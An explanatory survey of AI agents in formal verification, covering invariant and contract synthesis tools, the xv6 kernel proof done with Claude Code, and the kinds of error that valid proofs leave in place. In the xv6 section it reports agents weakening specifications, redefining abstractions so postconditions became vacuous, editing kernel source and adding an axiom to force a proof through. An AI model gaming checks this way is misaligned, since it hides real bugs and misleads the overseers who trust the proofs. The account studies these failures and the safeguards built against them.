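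Ye and colleagues also let agents write the code, though people still set the specifications. GPT-5.5 then completed 27 of the 43 projects, compared with 25 when it had to prove existing code correct. In five runs, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one, which still met the specifications because they didn't require the code to be fast. This made all 250 specifications in those runs provable, whereas the agents had proved only 201 for the original code.

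GPT-5.5 proved 86% of the individual specifications for the existing code and finished 25 projects, far more than it would have if each specification had an independent 86% chance of success. At those odds, it would finish a project with the average 63 specifications about once in 15,000 attempts. The failures must therefore cluster in certain projects. Ye and colleagues found that the unproved specifications in a project typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had never found.

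## Invariants and intermediate specifications: the middle of the work

The invariants that GPT-5.5 failed to find in Ye and colleagues' projects require different work from proof search. Someone has to invent them, because an invariant usually appears in neither the code nor the top-level theorem.

### Inventing an invariant

*Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several computers agree to commit or abort a transaction. Each computer votes. The coordinator then sends a commit signal if every vote was yes, or an abort signal if any computer voted no or crashed. A flag records whether any computer has voted no or crashed. One safety requirement is that no computer aborts unless the flag is on.

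We can't prove this requirement just by showing that no step can break it, because a step can break it from some states that satisfy it. Suppose one computer has received an abort signal, the flag is off, and no computer has acted yet. The requirement holds because no computer has aborted, but it becomes false when that computer aborts in the next step. The protocol never reaches such a state, but the requirement alone does not exclude it. The proof needs further facts that do, such as that the abort signal has gone either to every computer or to none. With enough such facts, the combined statement becomes inductive, meaning it is true at the start and every step preserves it.

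Cao and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the whole invariant at once, returning a counterexample after each failure. Opus made 44 attempts before time ran out. Each attempt contained 13 to 26 facts, many of them correct, but a single false fact makes the proof fail. Opus often claimed that an abort signal means some computer did not vote yes, which is wrong because a computer can vote yes and then crash. The counterexamples did not show which fact caused the failure, so the model kept switching between variants.

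Their tool, IC3Syn, breaks the problem into smaller questions:

1. A model checker looks for one state from which a single step would violate safety.
2. It searches backwards from that state. If the search reaches a starting state, the protocol has a real bug.
3. Otherwise, the language model proposes 10 to 15 facts that would exclude the state.
4. A second model checker discards proposals that are false in a small instance of the protocol, and the tool keeps only those that pass its remaining checks.

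The tool repeats this until its facts form an inductive invariant. For two-phase commit, this took 171 seconds and two calls to the language model.

IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the test, while Opus 4.6 alone found them for 23. Of the older tools, IC3PO solved 26 and SWISS 17. Endive, which relies on templates supplied by experts, solved 24 of the 28 protocols it shared with IC3Syn. With the weaker Gemini 3 Flash, IC3Syn still solved 27, more than Opus did alone. Most of the protocols come from an existing benchmark collection, so some of the invariants may have been in the models' training data. But memorization can't explain the whole result, since Opus failed on six protocols without the search procedure.

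These searches cover only small instances. Cao and colleagues extended the results to any number of computers by proving each invariant in TLAPS, a proof system for the protocol language TLA+. Agents wrote most of the proofs. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent across servers. Earlier research had produced a candidate invariant with 12 parts that TLAPS could not verify automatically, and Opus 4.6 then wrote the proofs.

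Veil, a protocol verifier built on Lean, combines these activities. According to Lean's *Veil*, users write a model of a protocol once, test it with model checking, and use counterexamples to find an inductive invariant. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura reports that Claude Code can infer most of the auxiliary invariants for simpler protocols within minutes. He doesn't say how many protocols this covers or give a success rate or baseline, so this is much weaker evidence than the IC3Syn results.

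### Trusted and untrusted specifications

A wrong invariant wastes time, but it cannot make a false theorem pass. The same is true of a wrong contract (a function's preconditions and postconditions) in the middle of a verified program. The contract has to guarantee everything the function's callers rely on, without guaranteeing more than its code delivers. The table shows which proof fails when the contract guarantees too much or too little.

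| Part of the contract | Demands or promises too little | Demands or promises too much |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The function's own proof | A caller's proof |
| Postcondition | A caller's proof | The function's own proof |

Such a contract is an untrusted specification, because any error in it that matters to the final result makes some proof fail. A specification is trusted if an error in it could go unnoticed while every proof succeeds. The same contract can be either, depending on where it is used. The contract of the largest-number function is untrusted inside the auction program, where a larger proof uses it, but it becomes trusted if a library offers the function to outside programmers who rely on the contract.

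This protection depends on a top-level theorem that a person has approved. If the auction's theorem required only that the winning price be one that somebody offered, a function that always returns the first bid would satisfy it. The function's contract would need to guarantee only that the result is in the list of bids. Every proof would succeed, but the auction could still sell to a low bidder. Checking the contracts below the theorem would not reveal the mistake, because it is in the theorem itself.

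Without an approved theorem, the only requirements on a contract come from other contracts. If the same model wrote them all, they can be weak or wrong in ways that are consistent with each other. An approved theorem also offers no protection if the model can change it, or if a contract describes outside code that nobody has proved meets the contract.

### Propose, check and repair

Tools that guess invariants existed long before language models. Daikon, the best known, runs a program and reports properties that held in every run it observed. If the test lists contain only positive numbers, it may report that the largest number is always positive. Houdini starts with a large set of candidate annotations and removes those that a verifier refutes until the verifier accepts the rest together. Language models can propose invariants that no fixed set of patterns includes, but these still need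 checking.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to C programs, using Frama-C as the verifier. It splits a program into pieces and handles each function before the functions that call it. For each function or loop, a model proposes annotations. SpecSyn keeps those that Frama-C can prove and returns the others to the model with the error messages.

This removes false annotations but not weak ones, so SpecSyn also tests the annotations against deliberately altered code. In the largest-number function, for example, it might change ">" to "<", making the function return the smallest number. The postcondition "the result is in the list" still holds for the altered function, so it is too weak to exclude it. SpecSyn shows the model the altered code and asks for a fact that distinguishes it from the original. It stops when the annotations rule out at least three quarters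 of the altered versions, or after five rounds.

The main test was whether the annotations allowed Frama-C to prove 1,421 target properties. SpecSyn succeeded on 1,022, compared with 883 for OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 510 for Preguss, a tool designed to rule out runtime errors such as invalid memory accesses. The results vary considerably with the kind of target:

| Targets | Number | SpecSyn | Codex | Preguss |
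|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour described in documentation and tests | 608 | 92% | 78% | 14% |
| Absence of runtime errors | 544 | 60% | 53% | 62% |
| Small benchmark programs, mostly needing loop invariants | 269 | 51% | 45% | 33% |

SpecSyn never revisits a contract once it has moved on, which causes trouble when the contract is too weak. Suppose the contract of the largest-number function guarantees only that the result is in the list. Frama-C accepts it, but the later proof that nobody outbid the auction's winner fails, and rewriting the auction's annotations cannot fix it. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model trace such a failure back to the earlier contract and strengthen it.

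SpecAgent also has a test that doesn't depend on a caller. Like the proof in Dafny's sample file, it checks whether a contract allows only one result, here by using Frama-C to prove that two calls with the same input return equal values. Models may edit only the annotations, which prevents an error that occurred with SpecGen, an older tool that makes a model reproduce the whole program. SpecGen changed the code of two test programs, which invalidated its results on them.

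SpecAgent proved 604 of 811 targets, against 523 for Codex, 468 for SpecSyn and 425 for Preguss. It proved all 140 targets for a parser of security certificates, which people originally took five months to verify. Its lead over SpecSyn may come partly from using a newer model, because SpecSyn's scores on three of the four groups of programs are identical to its April scores with GPT-5.

### When a contract records a bug

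Researchers call this task "specification synthesis", though Frama-C confirms only that the annotations agree with the code, not that they describe what the program ought to do. If the code has a bug, a contract derived from it describes the bug, and a stronger contract describes it more exactly. If a programmer had typed "<" by mistake in the largest-number function, SpecSyn's method could lead to a contract stating that the function returns the smallest number. Both Frama-C and SpecAgent's test with two calls would accept that contract.

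*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports a bug in CCC, a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One of the compiler's functions decides whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it first compares the word's first character with a list of 16 and rejects the word if there is no match. The list omits "n", so the function rejects "nullptr", a keyword in recent versions of C. When Claude Code wrote a contract from this function alone, it included the rule that a word starting with a character outside the list is not a keyword. The function satisfies that contract, so a check against it would miss the bug.

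If a compiler had an approved theorem stating that it accepts every valid C program, this contract would do no harm, because the proof of the theorem would fail and someone would trace the failure to the list of characters. CCC has no such theorem, so the contract itself would become the standard of correctness.

FM-Agent therefore begins with a function's callers. From each caller, a model infers what the function will receive and what it must return. It combines these expectations with the function's code and with outside knowledge, such as the C standard. For the keyword function, the resulting contract covered the keywords of every C standard from C89 to C23. The model then reasons about whether the code meets the contract. If it finds a problem, it has up to ten attempts to write a test that triggers the suspected bug, and FM-Agent reports the bug only if one of them does. In this case,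 a short program that assigned "nullptr" to a pointer triggered the bug.

In about two days, FM-Agent found 522 new bugs in four AI-written systems with a total of 277,000 lines of code. Of these bugs, 339 were in CCC. A simplified version that derived its contracts from the code alone found 57 bugs in CCC, but it also skipped the step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison does not show how much looking at callers helped. Ding and colleagues did not compare FM-Agent with formal verifiers, which would have needed formal contracts.

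FM-Agent's contracts are in English, and a language model judges whether the code meets them, so the method can find bugs but can't prove their absence. The callers may also have bugs. Functions at the top of a program have no callers, so their contracts have to come from outside knowledge and the implementation. These contracts are therefore the least independent of the code, although the top of the program is where a trusted specification belongs.

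### Where the intent comes from

The intent comes from each protocol's safety property in IC3Syn, and from the target properties in SpecSyn and SpecAgent. Doctoral students wrote the targets for three programs in the SpecSyn study, using documentation and test suites. The other SpecSyn targets and all of SpecAgent's came from earlier benchmarks. The models wrote the supporting contracts from the code, which did not matter because those contracts were untrusted. However, the students revised their targets until Frama-C could verify them, so the results do not show what would happen if the documentation and the code disagreed.

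Both studies also compared the generated annotations with reference annotations for 50 C programs. SpecSyn's annotations were 97% correct and covered 76% of the references, while SpecAgent's were 97% correct and covered 89%. Ma and colleagues explain that the students drafted most of the references from the implementation and refined them with Frama-C, so the code was the main source of intent. An annotation that described a bug could therefore count as correct and improve the score.

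*LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2026) presents a ten-step procedure for verifying published algorithms. Claude first turns the published description into pseudocode and a formal top-level contract. After a person reviews both and approves the contract, the software locks the contract and every definition it relies on. If the definitions were not locked, an agent could keep the requirement "the graph is connected" but redefine "connected" so that every graph qualifies. Claude then writes and tests the code, and can change the invariants and lemmas as the proof develops.

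Before attempting a proof, the workflow tests the proposed invariants on a Python version of the algorithm. It first checks that each fact holds in real runs. It then slightly changes the states from those runs, looking for one that satisfies the invariant but violates it after the next step, such as the state with a stray abort signal in two-phase commit. Finally, it removes facts one at a time to see which are needed. These tests are not proofs, but they keep the agent from trying to prove false statements. In seven cases where the agent had exhausted its other techniques, the tests showed that the statement was false.

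The procedure produced verified versions of 37 algorithms in about 74,500 lines of Dafny. The largest decides whether a graph stays connected after any two points are removed. Its proof took two weeks from the first pseudocode, and one of its invariants went through many revisions. A related algorithm remained unfinished after more than 16,000 lines. Wesselink and colleagues ran no controlled comparison with human-led verification, and they note that the models had probably encountered these well-known algorithms in training.

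Human involvement also varied. For Edmonds' blossom algorithm, which finds the largest set of edges in a graph that share no vertices, the person only chose the problem and monitored progress. Claude wrote the contracts, invariants and proof, drawing on a published description and an earlier verification in Isabelle. The intended behavior still came from sources outside the code, but the result depends on Claude having interpreted them correctly, which Dafny cannot check.

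## A case in detail: the xv6 kernel verified with AI agents

Wesselink and colleagues verified standalone algorithms. In an operating-system kernel, by contrast, hundreds of functions share the same data, several processor cores run them at once, and an interrupt can arrive between almost any two instructions. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying such a kernel, xv6, with Claude Code agents. They kept most of the transcripts and report the agents' failures at length, so theirs is the best available record of what people still had to do.

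The kernel has about 6,600 lines of C and assembly, and the verification has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. The work took two authors 102 days, or at most 204 person-days, compared with roughly 20 person-years for seL4 and its tools.

xv6 is a favourable case. MIT's *Xv6, a simple Unix-like teaching operating system* dates it to 2006 and names Unix Version 6 as its model, so its interface had been familiar for decades. Its maintainers, who include Kaashoek, state in *xv6 riscv* that they care more about simplifications than new features. Both authors had also worked on several verified file systems. Their results cannot show how a team without that experience would fare, or how the method would work on a large commercial kernel. On the other hand, nobody designed xv6 with proof in mind, and the authors changed little in it beyond fixing bugs.

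Zeldovich also co-wrote *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude Code.

### What the theorem covers

The top-level theorem concerns the bytes that the computer sends to its console. It implies that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can respond only with "hello world" or one of a few error messages. The theorem covers any sequence of certain commands that print text, write it to a file, read it back or pass it from one program to another, even if the power fails any number of times.

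For that short promise to hold, the kernel has to load the right programs from disk, start them with the right arguments, keep their memory separate and restore the file system after a crash. The shell and the other programs have to be correct too.

If a user types "echo xx > /sh", which overwrites the shell, the theorem still guarantees that the kernel's own data stay consistent, but it no longer guarantees anything about the output. The same applies after a user runs an unverified program in xv6's sandbox, because that program could print a fake shell prompt. In that case, the guarantee about output resumes when the machine reboots.

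The theorem also does not guarantee progress. A kernel that froze as soon as the user pressed Enter would satisfy it, since it would never print anything wrong. The theorem does not rule out information leaks either, because one process could learn another's data without any forbidden byte reaching the console. Kaashoek and Zeldovich list both as limitations.

### Who owns which memory

Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter that contains 5. Each core loads the value, adds one and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6, and one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time.

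The proof handles locks with concurrent separation logic, the method that the Iris library implements. In this logic, a proof about a piece of code may use a memory location only while it owns that location, and two pieces of code cannot own the same location at once. For a simple lock that protects some data, the invariant is

∃v. lock ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

Here "lock ↦ v" means the lock's memory location contains v, P stands for ownership of the protected data, and ∗ joins facts about separate resources. When v is 0, the lock is free and the invariant contains P. A core that changes the 0 to a 1 takes P out of the invariant and must put it back before resetting the lock to 0. In between, its proof can treat the counter as private and ignore the other cores.

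Somebody has to decide which invariant owns each piece of shared data in the kernel and when that ownership transfers. The finished proof has 30 families of invariants, 13 of them for the file system.

The authors chose to verify the compiled machine code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base but adds a lot of detail to the proof. For instance, xv6 finds a process's position in a table by dividing its byte offset by 360, the size of each entry. GCC compiles this division into a right shift by three bits, which divides by 8, followed by multiplication by a constant that undoes multiplication by 45 modulo 2⁶⁴. The proof has to show that these steps give the right answer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider work at this level of detail prohibitive for people.

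Agents wrote about 1.27 million of the 1.6 million lines, and tools generated the rest:

| Part of the development | Lines of Rocq |
|---|---|
| Kernel: specifications of functions | 85,030 |
| Kernel: proofs of whole functions | 445,970 |
| Kernel: abstractions and invariants | 145,938 |
| Kernel: device drivers, linking and start-up | 47,729 |
| User programs and claims about them | 263,801 |
| Logic, instruction rules and device models usable for other kernels | 265,349 |
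| Tests and old drafts | 12,457 |
| Generated by tools | 331,166 |

For each line of kernel source, there are about 13 lines of function specification and 68 lines of function proof. If people had to read all those specifications carefully, review alone would be a large project.

### What the two authors typed

The transcripts contain 6,058 prompts from the authors, totaling 160,091 words. The median prompt has 13 words, and a typical one tells an agent to finish the proof of a named function. Most of the longer ones are design decisions, in which the authors told an agent what abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. The longer half of the prompts contains at least three-quarters of the words.

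In response, the agents produced 489,448 messages over 2,153 hours of running time, including time spent waiting for Rocq. The subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and the authors also rented several computers.

These counts are somewhat low because Claude Code deletes old transcripts by default, and about 9% of the sessions are missing, mostly from two weeks early in the project. A bigger problem is that the record measures words, and nobody logged the hours the authors spent reading specifications, puzzling over stuck proofs or deciding what to prove. A 13-word prompt may have taken ten seconds or a morning of thought. Without those hours, the cost formula that fits seL4 fairly well can't be filled in for xv6.

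### What agents did with little help

Agents were effective at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification and the invariants defined ownership of the shared data. They also wrote new specifications and proofs with little supervision.

The agents were just as useful for repairs. Because the proof is about the compiled kernel, even a small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. The authors moved to a new version of the source 26 times. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours. In that update, the C code had gained a new check, so a specification had to change as well as the addresses. Together, the 25 repairs took 1.8% of the agents' time.

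After finishing the development in Rocq, the authors had an agent translate all of it into Lean, which took far less supervision than the original work. When one author switched the shared files to Lean, the other barely noticed anything except faster checking, because their conversations with the agents rarely touched on the syntax of either system.

### Where people had to step in

Agents were poor at inventing abstractions. In the file system, they first specified functions in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, which made the specifications long and fragile. The researchers forced them to define an inode (the record that describes one file), a directory and a file tree, and to restate the specifications in those terms. The agents could then finish proofs they had failed to complete before.

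Crashes caused a similar problem. For every system call, the agents had to show that the disk would still be consistent if the power failed and the recovery code then replayed the call's writes. xv6 records each group of changes in a log before applying them, so the authors insisted on dividing the proof at the log. The log's proof now shows that a group of changes takes effect completely or not at all, and the proofs of the code above the log don't have to cover recovery.

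Without a suitable abstraction, an agent tended to keep adding lemmas and case distinctions, sometimes for days, without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich would eventually discard the work and start again with a more precise goal. Page tables, crash consistency and the safety of running arbitrary user programs each took three rounds. They partly blamed themselves, writing that in these cases "we did not fully understand the problem". Ownership rules for concurrent code also needed manual effort.

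Revising existing specifications was the slowest part of the project, because strengthening a system call's specification or an invariant affected many other files. After 77 days the authors had proved that the kernel maintains its own invariants. When they went on to prove what "echo hello world" prints, many of the system-call specifications were slightly too weak. They and the agents found the gaps one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour.

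These difficulties complicate the argument that specification is what remains once AI finds the proofs. Most of the interventions the authors describe concern abstractions, ownership rules and the contracts of internal functions, which are all untrusted specifications, rather than the wording of the top-level theorem. Checking could show with little effort that a design had failed, but it often didn't show which design to try next.

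Agents may take over more of this work. One agent was stuck for about two days on the part of the kernel that keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. The authors then had two other agents review its design. The three exchanged drafts about ten times in a few hours, and every round exposed new problems. The first agent then completed the proof in about two hours. The authors still had to notice that the agent was stuck and set up the review.

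When they doubted a rough specification, they also asked an agent to prove it, expecting the proof to fail. The attempt would get stuck on exactly the cases that the specification had handled badly, and they revised it accordingly. This is practical only because a proof attempt takes so little effort.

### Weakened specifications and a vacuous theorem

Early in the project, a single file held a function's specification, its proof and the definitions behind both. Agents sometimes changed the specification to make the proof easier, or redefined an abstraction so that a postcondition became weaker or even vacuous. The authors then split the material into four files per function: one for the specification, one for the machine code, one for the proof, and one that links the function's proof to those of the functions it calls. This made it clear to agents which files they should not change.

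It did not stop every shortcut. To create a file, xv6 finds an unused inode on disk, marks it as taken, releases the disk block and then looks up the inode in memory. An agent could not prove that no other process would interfere between the last two steps. In one attempt, the agent changed the kernel's source code so that it did not release the block. The authors noticed because the agent had no permission to update the official copy of xv6. In another attempt, the agent added an axiom, which showed up in an automatic report of everything the top-level theorem assumes.

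The agent had been trying to prove something false, and either shortcut would have hidden the bug responsible. Another function marked a deleted file's inode as free before it had finished using the inode's entry in memory, so a second process could claim the inode too early. Under unlucky timing, the inode would then be lost until the next reboot.

No automatic check caught the most serious lapse. The project's theorem that the file system survives crashes assumed that the machine starts with a freshly made disk after every reboot, instead of the disk as the crash left it. Under that assumption no crash can do lasting damage, so the theorem was vacuous.

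An agent had recorded the problem in a design note, as one item in a long list of mostly irrelevant details, and the authors had not read the note in full. The project had accumulated 165,505 lines of design notes by the end, so they could hardly have read them all. They discovered the problem with the theorem only through a routine request that they might easily not have made. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent to archive the notes for completed work, and it replied that crash safety was not complete.

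### Why the function specifications needed little audit

The specifications of individual functions needed less care, because they do not appear in the top-level theorem. Each function's proof assumes the specifications of the functions it calls, and the linking files replace these assumptions with proofs. The chain of proofs ends at the first instruction the processor executes when switched on.

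If an agent writes a precondition that requires ownership of the same memory location twice, nothing can satisfy it. The function's own proof then succeeds vacuously, but the proof of its first caller fails because it can't establish the precondition, so Rocq rejects the top-level theorem.

A bug in console output surfaced in much the same way. Kernel messages and user programs' output took separate routes to the console. Each route checked that the output buffer had room before writing to it, but nothing stopped both from doing this at once and overfilling the buffer. Each route had its own valid proof, but the two proofs relied on separate invariants that both required ownership of the buffer, and the final theorem could not grant it to both.

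The proof could not determine how to fix this bug. Kernel messages had deliberately avoided the lock so that students could still print debugging information from a kernel they had broken. The authors decided that a verified kernel no longer needed this exception and made both routes use the same lock. They also removed a debugging command that listed the running processes without taking the proper locks.

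The project found 13 bugs: ten in the kernel and one each in the search program grep, the processor model and the tool that translates that model into Lean. Most of the kernel bugs involved timing, rare conditions or hardware settings that ordinary tests would easily miss.

One of these bugs, in the system call that ends a process, shows the limits of relying on the larger proof. xv6 identifies each process by a number, and unused entries in its process table have the number 0. Calling kill(0) marked the first unused entry as killed, so some future process would die immediately after it started. This broke none of the kernel's internal invariants, so a proof of kernel safety would still have succeeded. The authors discovered the bug while specifying the system calls, because an accurate description of kill(0) looked so odd. A contract copied from the code, like the one Claude Code first wrote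 for the C compiler's keyword function, would have specified the bug as intended behaviour unless someone noticed the oddity.

### What remains to be trusted

To find out what a reader of the console theorem would have to trust, the authors had Rocq list every definition that its statement depends on. Apart from the processor model, these definitions come to 4,627 lines:

- 1,591 lines describe the permitted console output and the rest of the theorem's conclusion.
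- 1,797 lines model the devices, including the disk.
- 1,202 lines model the machine as a whole and its shared memory.
- 37 lines describe the initial disk.

This is less than half a percent of what the agents wrote, but it is about 70% as long as the kernel's own source code. Reviewing it is far less work than reading the proof, but the saving over reading the program is much smaller. Another kernel for the same machine could reuse the definitions that model devices and memory.

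The processor model adds 21,212 lines, which a tool translates from the official description of RISC-V, the processor design that xv6 runs on. The trusted base also includes that tool, Rocq's checker, the command that lists the axioms, and a Python script that copies the compiled kernel into Rocq.

The authors tested the hardware models by running 77 short programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, then checking whether the models allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. Many did not matter for xv6, though the authors corrected several of these in the models anyway. Two others required changes to the proofs as well as the models. In one, the disk model completed requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. In the other, the original memory model let every core see every write at once, while a core on the emulator could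 briefly see an old value.

Proof attempts had not exposed either mistake, because both made the modelled machine better behaved than the real one and the kernel easier to verify. The bug in the official processor model instead made the kernel harder to verify. When one core deleted an entry from a page table, another core's modelled hardware could write the entry back. The authors could not prove their page-table invariant on such a machine, and that failure led them to the bug, which the model's developers confirmed.

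## Errors that a valid proof leaves in place, and what a reviewer must read

For a while, the xv6 project had a vacuous crash-safety theorem and a disk model that behaved better than the emulator's disk, and Rocq accepted every proof that relied on them. A system with a valid proof can still be wrong in five ways:

- The statement is too weak. A function that pads text to a given width provably returns the right number of characters, but the text looks misaligned because accents can count as characters.
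- The statement is vacuous. A test program for the data store Chapar checks that a post is not empty, but only in the case where the post reads "Uploaded".
- An assumption about the environment is false. Chapar's design assumes a reliable network, but its servers use a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.
- The statement leaves out a property that users need. No theorem about the replicated server Verdi limits its memory use, and it crashes if one copy falls too far behind.
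- The proof covers only part of the system. The compression library lean-zip crashes on a malformed archive because its archive reader has no theorems.

A weak statement is sometimes deliberate. Computer Things explains that the people who verified the padding function had reasons to settle for counting characters. Real alignment depends on the font and on Unicode, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long. Five Ms, for example, are usually wider than five vertical bars. It is also hard to define mathematically what a person will see as aligned.

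The classes also overlap. Programmers once proved binary search correct for integers of any size and then ran it on machine integers, where adding two large positions can overflow. This error counts as either a weak statement or a false assumption. The label matters less to a reviewer than the location of the mistake, which here is the meaning of "integer" rather than the theorem's text.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

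In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such errors in Chapar, Verdi and IronFleet. All three keep copies of data on several servers and have machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, simulated unreliable networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

| Where the bug lay | Bugs |
|---|---|
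| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers found no protocol bugs in more than eight months of looking. This is impressive because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs.

The connecting code is usually only a few hundred lines long, but nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. One of the other two involved a duplicated message in Chapar. A client stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". A second client reads the request and stores a reply. If the network then delivers the "NA" message again, the server reapplies it and restores "NA". A third client can then see the reply but not the request it answers, which Chapar is supposed to prevent.

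Verdi's memory problem arose in code generated from the verified part. When a server has been offline, another server runs a function that lists the entries the offline server missed. The function calls itself once per entry, and with more than 500,000 missed requests it runs out of stack memory. The proof is still valid because it does not cover stack memory.

IronFleet's developers disputed one of the two specification bugs. Networks can repeat requests, so a server should carry out each request only once. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the consistency property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include this guarantee. They added a comment to the source code. Fonseca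 and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect the guarantee.

Only two of the 16 bugs were in the specification, narrowly defined. But Fonseca and colleagues count assumptions about the environment as part of a specification, and most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code violated what the verified part assumed about the network or disk. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in that layer. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers focused on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in compilers and operating systems.

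### The lean-zip theorem and what it leaves open

lean-zip is the Lean version of the zlib compression library that de Moura described. Its main theorem is that, for all data below about a gigabyte and every compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

A do-nothing pair, in which both functions return their input unchanged, also satisfies this, because decompress(compress(data, level)) = decompress(data) = data.

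The theorem excludes compressors that lose information, because no decompressor could recover two different inputs from the same compressed form. But it doesn't specify what the decompressor does with files from other programs, or the size and format of the compressed output. Requiring the output to always be shorter than the input would make the specification impossible to meet. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so at least two inputs would have the same compressed form.

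*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* also reports round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE and gzip, but a compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy those too. The paper's evidence that the Lean version does more than this is that it passed zlib's existing test suite before anyone proved the theorems. Parts of the library, such as its Huffman codes (which give common symbols shorter codes), also have proofs, but a theorem about a part constrains the final output only if another theorem connects that part to the output.

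A stronger specification would define the compressed format itself. Senjak (2018) wrote one for DEFLATE in Coq, now called Rocq. Because nobody could prove that this definition matched the written standard, Senjak tested it on the Canterbury Corpus, a standard collection of files for comparing compressors.

A reader should also notice the gigabyte limit, which De Moura describes as a by-product of how the AI built its proof, not a limit anyone wanted. A later version of the Lean theorem replaces it with a maximum output size that the caller chooses.

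*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because signs that the code was verified might have led the agent to give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect invalid memory accesses, and wrote 48 malicious files. It found no memory error in the verified code in 105,823,818 runs, but it did find two bugs outside that code.

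The first error is in lean-zip's archive reader. A ZIP file records the size of each item it contains, and lean-zip tries to read that many bytes without checking whether the file is large enough. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes therefore makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program checks the size first.

The second is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program then reads far more data than that into the space. The bug affected every version of Lean until then, and every lean-zip theorem depended on the runtime being correct. A ZIP file can trigger the bug through the same unchecked size, so a verified archive reader could have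 blocked this route, though not others.

The absence of memory errors in the verified code is good evidence about Lean but weaker evidence about the theorems. The tools looked for crashes and invalid memory accesses, not wrong output, and Lean's design already prevents most memory errors. The archive reader, also written in Lean, had no memory error of its own even though no theorems had been proved about it. A 2011 study offers a better comparison. It tested C compilers on programs generated by a tool called Csmith, and found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end.

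### Reading the statement and its definitions

A reviewer who skips the proof still has to examine the statement, the definitions it uses, the axioms the proof relies on, and the rest of the trusted base.

Even a detailed statement can leave a gap. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a blog post, describes a Lean decompressor for Zstandard, a format that decodes data with a table of numbered rows. Each row contains a symbol to output, a number of bits to read, and a base number to add to those bits to find the next row. Language models proved in about 20 minutes that the table-building function, whenever it produces a table, meets four conditions:

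1. The table has the right number of rows.
2. Each symbol has the right number of rows for its probability.
3. Every step leads to a row that exists.
4. For each symbol in use and each possible next row, exactly one of the symbol's rows leads there.

Swapping a row for the symbol A with a row for B in a correct table leaves all four conditions true, because none of them depends on a row's position. But the decoder then outputs B where the file encodes A. As with lean-zip, ordinary tests help catch this kind of error. The blogger also compared the function's output with three sample tables from the format's official description, and a swapped row in any of those would have made a test fail.

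The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, has a much more favourable ratio of statement to proof. Alpöge made it with Claude, and it has 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the formal statement, which takes up two lines. In ordinary notation it reads:

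For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

To check each condition, a reviewer must know both the mathematics and Lean. The hypothesis has always excluded the negative even numbers, which are known zeros. The statement also excludes s = 1, where the function is undefined, because Lean requires every function to return a value for every input and the value it returns there is meaningless. Even the meaning of "1/2" depends on context. Here it is a real number, but Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers, which would make 1/2 equal 0.

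The zeta function also needs a definition. Its familiar formula, 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, works only where the real part of s is greater than 1, and the zeros lie elsewhere. When Sutherland exported the statements of this theorem and four related ones, without their proofs, the file contained 51,692 declarations, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Many are lemmas that a machine can check, but the definitions among them determine what the theorem means.

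Other people had already done most of this reading. The definition comes from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) published the formal statement 16 months before Alpöge's proof. The same project used this body of definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. A serious mistake in the definitions would probably have made that proof fail, much as a larger program can expose a bad contract.

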